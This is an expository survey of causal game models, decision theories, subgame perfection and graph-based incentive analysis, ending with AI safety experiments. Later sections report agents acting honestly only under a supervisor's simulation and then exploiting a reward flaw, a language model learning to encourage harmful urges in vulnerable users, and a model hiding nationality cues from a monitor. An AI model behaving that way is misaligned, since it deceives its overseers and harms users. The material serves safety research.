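Some recent models represent strategic changes but not how rational agents would respond. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how to turn a structural causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on an agent's variable. An analyst can then study how agents' strategic decisions affect the other variables.

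Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym's *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems* develops a logic in which an intervention replaces the rule by which part of a system changes its behaviour. In one example, component A cycles through three behaviours, and component B switches permanently if it updates while A is in its second behaviour. Giving A a new rule that keeps it in its starting behaviour therefore stops B from ever switching.

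When an agent changes its policy, it makes this kind of intervention on the components it controls. If two parts of a system affect each other only through a shared interface, what engineers have established about one part still holds after a change inside the other that leaves the interface unchanged. They can then check, without re-examining the whole system, whether an allowed change guarantees some safety property.

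A policy change in this logic replaces only the rules of the agents who make it, so it works like a post-policy intervention. To represent the public lottery for university places, a modeller would have to solve the game to find the firm's new hiring rule, then enter that rule as a second change.

### Imagining a different action or a different rule

Agents also have to imagine changes when they compare their options. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanism variables to show how theories of rational choice differ. Under some theories, an agent should consider changing its action, and under others, its rule.

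One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The source code S determines both programs' decision rules, and each rule determines that program's action, so the programs always make the same choice, but neither one's action affects the other's. Let c be the probability that the other program cooperates.

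| What the program considers | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its action as evidence | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Changing its own action | 3c | 1 + 4c | Defect |
| Changing its own rule | 3c | 1 + 4c | Defect |
| Changing the rule in both programs | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Evidential decision theory treats cooperating as evidence that the other program cooperates too, so cooperating looks better by 2. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, which breaks the link with the source code and leaves c unchanged, so defecting is better by 1 + c. Two programs that use causal decision theory get 1 each.

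A program that chooses a rule instead of an action still does better by defecting if changing its rule leaves the other program's rule the same. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation because it treats the rule as the output of the shared code, so changing the rule changes what the code does wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation, as opposed to physical causation.

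The choice between action and rule matters in a problem called Transparent Newcomb. An agent sees two transparent boxes and can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the agent to take only that box if the agent saw it full. Otherwise it is empty.

Suppose the second box is full. An agent that considers changing its action will take both boxes, because the money is already there and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, so an agent that reasons this way expects only

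0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that considers changing its rule, before taking account of what it sees, also considers how the predictor would respond. If its rule is to take only the second box when that box is full and both boxes otherwise, it expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Physical causation is enough here, because the prediction depends on the agent's rule. The predictor is like the firm that hears about the lottery before it sets its hiring policy, while changing the action is like sending a worker to university after the firm has set that policy.

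The mechanised graph also avoids a paradox. If the predictor tried to foresee the action itself, the agent could make every prediction wrong by taking both boxes when the second was full and only the second when it was empty. The graph of this version has a cycle, with one arrow from the action to the prediction and another from the prediction to the action. If the prediction depends on the rule instead, the arrows run from the rule to the prediction and from the prediction to the action, so there is no cycle.

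MacDermott and colleagues also describe a theory that treats the rule as evidence instead of intervening on it. Like functional decision theory, it recommends cooperating with the copy and leaving the $1,000 when the second box is full. It also has a practical advantage, because researchers can estimate the quantities it requires by observing agents with different rules. An experimenter can measure the physical effect of a rule by assigning rules to agents at random, but no one has yet explained, even in principle, how to measure the effect of a logical change.

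MacDermott and colleagues expect these questions to matter for AI systems, which people can copy and whose code other agents may be able to inspect. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another, and these proposals could fail if the systems reason that they should cooperate with each other instead.

In the example with identical programs, a programmer can make both cooperate through an ordinary physical change, by editing the source code before either program runs. Each program then gets 3. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether a program that is already running should choose as if it were that programmer.

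## Solving a game part by part with subgame-perfect reasoning

The answer to a causal question about a game depends on which equilibria the modeller counts, and some Nash equilibria rest on plans that an agent would drop if it had to act on them. Suppose a shop warns a rival that it will start a price war if the rival opens next door. A price war would give each of them −1, while sharing the trade would give the shop 2 and the rival 1. If the rival stays away, the shop gets 4 and the rival gets 0.

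It is a Nash equilibrium for the rival to stay away and the shop to plan a price war if the rival opens. The rival prefers 0 to −1, and the shop can't gain by changing its plan, because it never has to carry the plan out. But if the rival did open, the shop would do better to share the trade, so game theorists call its plan a non-credible threat.

Subgame-perfect reasoning rules out such plans by requiring agents to choose well in situations that never arise. It also lets the modeller solve a large game one part at a time.

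### Two robots in a warehouse

Hammond and colleagues' example is a game between two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and chooses to move either quickly or slowly (D_1). Robot two keeps the warehouse tidy. It sees robot one's speed, but not whether anything has broken, and decides whether to patrol (D_2). Something breaks (B) with probability 1/3 if robot one moves quickly, and never if it moves slowly.

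Robot one gets 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 if something breaks. If robot two patrols, it repairs any damage, but half the time it also blocks robot one, which then gets 0. Robot two gets 6 if everything is working at the end and loses 1 for patrolling.

If robot one moves quickly, breakages cost it 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average. It therefore expects 5 − 1 = 4 without a patrol and half of that, 2, with one. Robot two gets 6 − 1 = 5 if it patrols and 6 × 2/3 = 4 if it doesn't. Working out the slow case in the same way gives this table, with robot one's payoff first in each cell:

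| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Suppose robot two always patrols. Robot one then gets 2 by moving quickly and 1 by moving slowly, so it moves quickly. After a quick move, robot two gets 5 by patrolling and 4 by staying put, so these choices form a Nash equilibrium. But after a slow move, robot two would get 6 by staying put and only 5 by patrolling, so its plan for that case is bad. Unlike the shop, robot two doesn't benefit from its plan, because it would get more if robot one moved slowly, and the plan discourages that.

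To find all the Nash equilibria, let a be the probability that robot two patrols after a quick move and b the probability that it patrols after a slow one. Robot one's expected payoff is 4 − 2a from moving quickly and 2 − b from moving slowly. Moving quickly is at least as good whatever robot two does, and the two payoffs are equal only when a = 1 and b = 0. In every equilibrium, a = 1, and either robot one always moves quickly and b can take any value, or b = 0 and robot one can move quickly with any probability.

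### Finding the parts

The idea of a subgame comes from game trees, which show a game as a branching sequence of moves. Koller and Milch used s-reachability to find decision rules that can be worked out separately. Later, in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) defined subgames for these diagrams and the two kinds of equilibrium described below.

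An s-subgame is a part of a causal game that a modeller can solve without knowing the mechanisms outside it. The variables in it must meet two conditions:

- **Relevance:** for every decision in the part, the part also contains every variable that is s-reachable from that decision, meaning that its mechanism can matter to the best rule there.
- **Paths:** if a directed path connects two variables in the part, the part also contains every variable along the path.

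In the robots game, D_1 has arrows to D_2, B and U_1, while B and D_2 each have arrows to both utilities. Robot two's best rule depends on how often things break and on its own payoffs, but not on robot one's rule, because robot two sees what robot one does. D_2, B and U_2 therefore meet both conditions. But robot one's best rule depends on robot two's, so any part that contains D_1 must also contain D_2 and everything relevant to it. The only such part is the whole game.

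We turn a part into a game we can solve by fixing the values of the outside variables that have arrows into it. Fixing D_1 gives two s-subgames, one after a quick move and one after a slow move. An s-subgame is feasible if some policy profile gives the fixed values positive probability. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible s-subgame. The whole game counts as one of its own s-subgames, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

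When every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that its own decision rules form no cycle, the modeller can find such an equilibrium by working from the inside out:

1. Use s-reachability to find which decision rules depend on which others.
2. Group together any rules that depend on one another in a cycle. A rule that belongs to no cycle forms a group by itself.
3. Start with a group that depends on no rule outside it, and find a Nash equilibrium for each setting of the outside variables.
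4. Put the resulting rules into the game as fixed distributions, so that those decisions become chance variables. Then repeat step 3 with the next group.

If a group has several equilibria, the modeller has to follow each of them to find all the solutions.

For the robots, we start with D_2. Robot two gets 5 if it patrols. If it doesn't, it gets 4 after a quick move and 6 after a slow one, so it patrols only after a quick move. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore has a = 1 and b = 0, but robot one can move quickly, slowly or at random.

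Ruling out "always patrol" can matter even when it doesn't change what we observe. If robot one always moves quickly, robot two patrols every time under either rule. Now suppose somebody forces robot one to move slowly after both robots have settled on their rules. Robot one's expected payoff could be anything from 1 to 2 if we allow every Nash equilibrium, but it is 2 if we allow only subgame-perfect equilibria. The results differ because an intervention can create situations that never arose before, and the payoff then depends on what robot two planned to do in them.

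### Allowing for small mistakes

Trembling-hand perfection determines how fast robot one will move, which subgame perfection leaves open. It keeps only the equilibria that survive if agents occasionally make mistakes. To define it, we consider versions of the game in which every agent must take every available action with at least some small probability in every situation. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

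Suppose robot two mistakenly fails to patrol with probability ε after a quick move, and mistakenly patrols with probability δ after a slow one. Robot one then expects:

- Moving quickly: 2(1 − ε) + 4ε = 2 + 2ε
- Moving slowly: 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ

Both kinds of mistake make moving quickly the better choice for robot one, so it moves slowly only by mistake. Because those mistakes do happen, robot two's response to a slow move affects its own expected utility, and it must choose not to patrol after one. Only one equilibrium remains, in which robot one always moves quickly and robot two patrols only after a quick move. Robot two gets 5, compared with 6 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium where robot one always moves slowly.

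### Subgame perfection as a rationality relation

Subgame perfection also fits into the mechanised graph as a rationality relation, the statement of which rules an agent may choose given the other mechanisms m:

R_D(m) = the decision rules for D that maximise the agent's expected utility in every feasible s-subgame containing D, given m

For robot two, this excludes "always patrol", because that rule is not the best one in the s-subgame after a slow move.

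Hammond and colleagues state that if every agent has sufficient recall, the policy profiles that satisfy all these relations are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. Their proof also assumes that each step of the inside-out procedure adds at most one decision per agent, as in the robots game. The result holds under that assumption, but sufficient recall alone doesn't guarantee it.

An invented game shows what can go wrong. Ann first decides whether to stay out or go in. She then chooses heads or tails, remembering her first decision. Ben also chooses heads or tails, without seeing either of Ann's decisions. Ann gets 1 for staying out. If she goes in, she gets 2 if her heads-or-tails choice matches Ben's and 0 otherwise. Ben gets 1 for choosing heads when Ann stays out or tails when she goes in, and 0 otherwise.

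Ann has sufficient recall, because her rule for the coin doesn't depend directly on her rule for going in. But her rule for going in depends on her rule for the coin, which depends on Ben's rule, which depends on her rule for going in. All three rules form one cycle, so the only s-subgame containing a decision is the whole game.

Suppose Ann stays out and would choose tails if she went in, while Ben always chooses heads. Every relation holds. Going in would give Ann 0 with her current plan for the coin, and changing only that plan would make no difference while she stays out. But she could get 2 by going in and choosing heads, so this isn't even a Nash equilibrium. In a game like this, the modeller has to check changes to an agent's whole policy as well as to its individual rules. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium still satisfies the relations, but some profiles that satisfy them may not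 be equilibria.

Sufficient recall guarantees that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Without it, there may be none, even if agents can use mixed policies. Hammond and colleagues show this by extending their game in which one player makes two choices but cannot see the first when making the second. In the original game's only equilibrium, the player randomly picks a plan in which the two choices agree.

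The extended game adds a player who sees a signal about one of the two choices and whose payoff depends on the other. How to read the signal depends on a fourth player's action, which the player reading it can't see. The s-reachability test assumes that an agent randomises independently at each decision. If the two choices were independent, the signal would be useless and the fourth player's action wouldn't matter, so the graph treats that player's two possible actions as giving separate s-subgames. But the choices agree, which makes the signal useful. The best response to it in one s-subgame is the opposite of the best response in the other, so no single rule can be right in both.

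### Why the graph can have more subgames than the tree

A game tree has a separate node for every history that could lead to a decision. Two nodes belong to the same information set if the player deciding there can't tell them apart. A subgame consists of a node and everything that follows it, provided that no information set has nodes both inside and outside the subgame.

In the job-market game, the firm can't see the worker's type, so its information sets connect the branch for hard workers to the branch for lazy ones. This leaves the tree with no subgame smaller than the whole game. The graph doesn't have one either, because the worker's rule and the firm's rule depend on each other. Subgame perfection therefore rules out none of the equilibria found earlier for this game.

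Hammond and colleagues then change the game so that the firm cares whether the worker has been to university, not whether the worker is hard-working. Only the payoffs at the ends of the tree's branches change, so the tree keeps the same shape and still has no smaller subgames. But the graph loses the arrow from the worker's type (T) to the firm's utility (U_F). Once the firm has seen the worker's education (E), knowing the worker's rule doesn't help it decide whether to hire (H).

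The graph now contains three smaller parts that can stand alone:

- H and U_F
- H, U_F and the worker's utility (U_W)
- E, H, U_F and U_W

A part that contained T and H but not E would break the condition on paths, because the path T → E → H runs through E.

Some invented payoffs show why the extra subgames matter. Suppose the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring anyone else, −1 for rejecting a graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone else. The worker's payoffs are as before. The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium:

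| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Subgame-perfect in the tree? | Subgame-perfect in the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | All graduates; others with probability 0.6 or less | Yes | Only if it hires no one else |
| Nobody | No one without a degree; graduates with probability 0.2 or less | Yes | No |

In the second kind, workers stay away from university because a degree probably won't get them a job, so the firm never has to reject a graduate. If it did meet one, it would get 3 from hiring and −1 from rejecting. The tree has no subgame where we can apply that comparison, because the firm doesn't know the graduate's type. The graph shows that the type makes no difference to the firm, so we can solve its decision separately for graduates and non-graduates.

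Subgame perfection is therefore a stricter requirement in the graph than in the tree. An analyst who prefers trees could instead rule out the second kind of equilibrium with trembling-hand perfection. If workers sometimes go to university by mistake, the firm meets some graduates and does best by hiring them.

### Translating between graphs and trees

To turn a graph into a tree, we put the variables in an order where parents come before their children, and branch on each variable in turn. Two nodes for the same decision belong to the same information set if the agent observes the same values at both. The tree can be exponentially larger than the graph. The robots game has eight endpoints if B has its own branches, or four if we average over breakages first.

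Converting a tree to a graph requires information that the tree doesn't record. For example, the job-market tree has one node for a hard worker's decision about university and another for a lazy worker's, and the modeller has to specify that these are the same variable in two different situations. Treating every information set as a separate variable also gives a correct graph, but usually a larger one.

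Hammond and colleagues prove that translating between the graph and the tree, in either direction, preserves every agent's expected utility and the available policies, except for choices in situations that no policy could bring about. Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria therefore carry over both ways. Every subgame of the tree has a matching s-subgame in the graph, with payoffs that differ at most by a constant, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the graph is always subgame-perfect in the tree. The reverse can fail, as it does for the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university.

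Trees still have some advantages over graphs. If a game ends immediately after one move but continues for several rounds after another, a tree shows this directly. A graph has to include the later variables in both cases, even though they have no meaning in the first. Game theorists have also developed many more kinds of equilibrium for trees.

### How much time it saves

Hammond and colleagues timed the method on games with one to nine agents, who all choose heads or tails at the same time. The first agent gets 1 if everyone chooses heads and 0 otherwise. The other agents play matching pennies in pairs.

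In the graph, each pair forms its own s-subgame, so a solver can solve the pairs first. Each player in a pair chooses heads half the time. The first agent's best response is then heads, although with nine agents this pays off only once in 256 rounds on average. The tree for nine agents has 512 endpoints and no smaller subgames, because no agent sees another's choice. A solver working from the tree has to solve for all nine agents together.

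Finding an equilibrium of the nine-agent game took about a thousand times longer from the tree than from the graph, averaged over seven runs. These games suit the method unusually well, since almost every agent belongs to a small group that can ignore everyone else. Hammond and colleagues expect the times to be similar when a game has no smaller s-subgames. The test also used different software for the tree and the graph, which could explain part of the gap.

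The program for graphs was PyCID, an open-source Python library. The user lists the edges, assigns the decisions and utilities to agents, and supplies the probabilities and payoffs. PyCID then follows the inside-out procedure. Koller and Milch's original algorithm returned a single equilibrium, whereas PyCID looks for every equilibrium. According to Fox, PyCID was guaranteed in 2024 to find every subgame-perfect equilibrium in deterministic policies. The robots game has two such equilibria, one in which robot one moves quickly and one in which it moves slowly.

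The guarantees for random policies were weaker. PyCID would find at least one Nash equilibrium in any game, but it was certain to find all of them only if the smallest proper subgame had at most two agents.

### Agents that learn only from what happens to them

Subgame perfection is a strong assumption for a program that learns from experience, because training doesn't determine what the program does in situations it never meets. For example, if robot one always moves quickly during training, robot two gets the same reward from "always patrol" as from "patrol only after a quick move".

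The problem can also sustain itself. If robot two always patrols, robot one gets 2 for moving quickly and 1 for moving slowly, so it has a reason to avoid slow moves. Robot two then never gets the experience that would correct its rule.

Occasional slow moves may not be enough to fix this if robot two settles for a good-enough rule. With a margin of 0.05, it could keep patrolling every time if slow moves made up at most 5% of rounds. Trembling-hand perfection rules this out because it requires an exact best response, however rare the mistakes are.

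A modeller who doubts that an agent has learned to handle rare situations can use the ordinary best-response relation instead. Robot two's acceptable rules then depend on which speeds it actually sees, so the graph gains an edge from robot one's rule to robot two's. This edge creates a cycle between the two rules, and the modeller has to solve the whole game at once, which is harder. The predictions also become less precise. If somebody forces robot one to move slowly, its predicted payoff is anything between 1 and 2, rather than exactly 2.

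Hammond and colleagues suggest that settable systems may be a better choice if the details of the learning process matter. If the trained program is available, the modeller can make robot one move slowly in some test rounds and record how often robot two patrols.

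## Checking a model against systems that were first drawn wrongly

Solving a game correctly doesn't help if the modeller drew the wrong graph. Kenton and colleagues re-examine three machine-learning systems that are easy to misrepresent in a diagram: a recommender, a learner with two trained parts, and an agent whose actions a human can override. Two of the misleading diagrams came from earlier papers by Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the correction.

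### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues consider a program that recommends posts and earns a reward when the user clicks. Its designers don't want it to change people's opinions to get more clicks. They look for this risk by checking for an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it could change its utility by influencing that variable. A graph allows such an incentive on X if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Let D be the choice of posts, O_1 and O_2 the user's opinions before and after seeing them, and U the number of clicks. The path D → O_2 → U means the program may have an incentive to influence opinions.

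The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts. The program receives an estimate E of the user's initial opinions O_1, and the predicted clicks U depend only on E and the posts D. The arrows are now O_1 → E, O_1 → O_2, D → O_2, E → D, E → U and D → U. The posts can still change the user's later opinions O_2, but no path runs from O_2 to U, so the graph shows no incentive to change them.

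Whether this conclusion holds depends on where the predictor came from. In an invented example, all users start out moderate, and the program can show each of them a series of neutral posts or a series of political ones. Users click on 50% of the neutral posts. Those who stay moderate click on 30% of the political posts, and those who become more extreme click on 80%. If the political series made 60% of past users more extreme, its click rate in the records is

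0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

A predictor trained on these records rates the political series above the neutral one, so the program learns to show political posts. If the political series had made only 20% of users more extreme, its click rate would have been 0.40, and the program would have learned to show neutral posts.

The program's rule therefore responds to how posts change opinions, along the path M_O2 → M_U → M_D. The plain graph can't show the edge M_O2 → M_U because it points to the mechanism of a utility.

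Two experiments show where the response comes from. In the first, the experimenter changes how strongly posts affect opinions, collects new click records, and retrains both the predictor and the recommender, and the recommender's rule changes. In the second, the experimenter makes the same change but keeps the old predictor, and the rule stays the same. Someone who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the plain graph was sufficient.

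Kenton and colleagues say that the path from M_O2 to M_D can be read as goal-directed influence on the user. The plain graph still supports the narrower claim that, with the predictor fixed, changing the current user's opinions does not benefit the program. But the program will keep showing the posts that changed opinions in the past, even to a user whose opinions never change.

Everitt and colleagues meant a different predictor. They warned that it must predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effects of earlier posts on that user's opinions. It could, for example, be trained to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. In the example, this predictor would give the political posts 0.30 no matter how many users they made extreme, so the edge M_O2 → M_U would be absent.

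Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this reading. They calculate the agent's reward as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values, or had changed as they would under some default policy. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the agent should maximise, so the designer needs further assumptions or an approximation.

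In a simulation where users become more interested in whatever they see, the method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An agent with no incentive to change people's opinions can therefore still change them as a side effect.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graph-based incentive analysis only when no non-decision mechanism has an incoming edge. Their theorem about converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back needs a similar condition. A violation is a reason to check the analysis more closely, but it doesn't prove the analysis wrong. The lamp in the mouse example violates the condition without changing the mouse's incentives. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work could extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms.

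### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic learner is a reinforcement-learning program with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. For a task with one step, the variables are:

- Q, the critic's list of estimates
- A, the actor's action
- S and R, the resulting state and reward
- Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, which is the actor's utility
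- W = −(R − Y)², the critic's utility, which is highest when the estimate is exactly right

The arrows are A → S → R → W, A → Y, Q → Y and Y → W. According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as a chance node. The only directed path from Q to W then runs through Y, so the graph shows no incentive to influence the state or the reward. This must be wrong, because the system learns to get reward by acting on its surroundings.

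Suppose going left gives a reward of 3 and going right gives 5. The critic learns these rewards, and the actor goes right. If someone raises the reward for going left to 8 and the learner keeps trying both actions, the critic's estimate for going left rises to 8 and the actor switches to going left. The whole system has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve.

To find out which parts are agents, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time. If the actor's utility becomes the negative of the critic's estimate, the actor chooses the action with the lowest estimate. It still does this when W no longer depends on Y, but it stops responding to the change in utility once A has no effect on Y or S. The edge M_Y → M_A is therefore terminal, so A is a decision and Y is its utility. The same tests show that Q is a decision with utility W.

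Changing the state's mechanism, M_S, has no effect on the actor when the critic's rule is held fixed. Changing M_S does alter the critic's estimates when the actor's rule is fixed to choose at random. M_S therefore affects the actor only along the path M_S → M_Q → M_A.

The correct graph has two agents, but a simpler one-agent graph is also accurate. It keeps only A → S → R, with A as the decision and R as the utility. Here M_A covers both the actor's and the critic's learning, so it responds directly to M_S. The path A → S → R shows the expected incentive to influence the state.

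In the two-agent graph, neither agent has this incentive by itself, because the actor's utility isn't downstream of the state and the critic's estimates don't affect the state. The influence comes from the two agents together, and Kenton and colleagues note that describing it would require an incentive concept for several agents. The one-agent graph is therefore better for asking what the system is trying to influence, though the two-agent graph can help explain why the system fails. If the actor always goes right, the critic never learns that going left is now worth 8, so the actor doesn't switch.

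Applying the condition from the recommender case would have exposed the mistake in the first diagram, which treats A as a chance node even though M_A has incoming edges from M_Q and M_Y.

### Actions that a human can override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. Their diagram has an arrow from a node for the override rule to a decision node for the agent's policy. They explain that the learned policy can depend on the override rule even if the learner never observes that rule. An arrow into a decision is normally an information edge, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent knows about each override in advance.

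Kenton and colleagues' graph separates the object level from the mechanism level. The agent observes the state and chooses D, the human may replace D with another action X, and X affects the next state. The edge M_X → M_D shows that the agent's rule adapts to how overrides work, but the agent has no information about whether a particular action will be overridden.

In an invented example, a robot gets 10 for a fast delivery and 4 for a slow one. A human sometimes stops fast deliveries, and the robot then gets 0.

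| | Human stops 50% of fast deliveries | Human stops 70% of fast deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Robot knows in advance when the human will step in | 7 | 5.8 |
| Robot adapts only to how often the human steps in | 5 (always fast) | 4 (always slow) |
| Robot ignores overrides | 5 (always fast) | 3 (always fast) |

The experimenter can tell the first two robots apart by deciding in advance which rounds to override and checking whether the trained robot goes slowly in exactly those rounds. Telling the last two apart requires retraining the robot with a different override rate.

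The third robot is realistic. Q-learning, a common algorithm, assigns each reward to the action actually carried out. It learns that a fast delivery is worth 10 and being stopped is worth 0, so it chooses fast delivery however often the human steps in. Langlois and Everitt prove that, with enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. The graph for such a learner has no edge M_X → M_D. Kenton and colleagues include that edge because they assume that agents play best responses.

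Langlois and Everitt also tested learners that a supervisor checks by simulation. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and gets the other task 10% of the time. In the real task, it gets 2 for doing the work honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulated task, it gets 0 and 1. Before the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, stops the agent at a cost of 3. The results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm, and the average rewards below follow from the payoffs:

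| Algorithm | Preferred task | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa, which allows for overrides only at later steps | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that preferred the real task and always worked honestly would get 1.8. The policy found by evolution strategies does better because honest work in simulation keeps the supervisor from stepping in. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. In another test, however, Q-learning did not avoid a bottle of whisky that made its later moves partly random.

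This supervisor responds to the agent's rule, not just its current action. The mechanised graph therefore needs an edge from the rule for the simulated task to the mechanism for overrides in the real one. That mechanism doesn't belong to a decision, so the condition for trusting incentive analysis fails. The result also gives one answer to a question Kenton and colleagues left open, about which artificial agents learn to benefit from the effect of their own rule on someone else's behaviour. Agents trained with evolution strategies can, because these methods score a policy only by its total reward.

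### Questions to ask before trusting a diagram

The three cases suggest four checks:

1. What level is each node on? Whether a human overrides today's action is an object-level variable, but how often the human does so is part of a mechanism.
2. How would someone set each mechanism, and could the agent learn about the change? Changing how users respond tells us little about a recommender if nobody retrains it.
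3. Which mechanisms are trained on others? For every trained part, including a predictor or a reward model, the modeller should trace where its data came from and draw the corresponding edges.
4. Does training count as part of the system? The actor-critic learner adapts while it is learning, but its finished policy may not. Kenton and colleagues usually include the training process, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

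### Tests on language models

Researchers have run related experiments on language models without using mechanised graphs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described harmful urges, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage only them.

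The second check helps interpret this result. Changing one user's description changes an object-level variable, and the trained model gives a different answer. To find out whether the model's rule depends on how users give ratings, an experimenter has to change the ratings and retrain the model. Testing only the finished model can also miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

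Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) use an ordinary influence diagram to design a safer training method. At each step, the model is trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove from the diagram that this gives the model an incentive to control the current state and its rewards, but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives to control all of them.

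In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

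The problem returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of the overseer's judgement. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used its decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. This resembles the recommender mistake. Drawing approval as a single node leaves the diagram looking the same as before and hides the frozen model's response to summaries inside the approval mechanism. Adding the frozen model's decision as a node shows the path from the summary to the approval.

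Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, varies the source of approval in a small simulated world with no language model. The program is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, the program cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. With the best approval model trained on examples, Heath also saw no cheating, but the program did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That program had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

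When the model isn't retrained, the experimenter needs another way to make it respond to a change, and a sentence in the prompt may not be enough. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that merely describing an incentive in the prompt didn't change models' behaviour in any of the four tasks where this was tested. So if a model's behaviour stays the same when the prompt describes new payoffs, its rule may still depend on payoffs.

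*Instrumental Choices* (2026) instead builds most of the incentive into the environment, using documents, deadlines and blocked routes. It compares the model's behavior when a permitted action is useful with its behavior when the same action is equally permitted but useless. This comparison is close to the goal check for terminal edges.

A model that doesn't respond may also lack the ability or motivation to do so. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models used their abilities to pursue a given goal, and found that most did not use them fully. The assumption that agents always play best responses is therefore doubtful for those models, even on tasks they can do.

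The fourth check matters most when researchers ask whose goal a model is pursuing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that some experiments provide evidence of a causal mechanism behind a model's deception, but none of the designs tested could show that the deceptive goal was the model's own. Training and the prompt determine the model's response, apart from random variation, so the goal may have come entirely from outside the model. A modeller could treat the model, its training and its prompt as one system and test whether that system adapts when deception stops being useful. If it does, the system counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the test doesn't show which part the goal came from.
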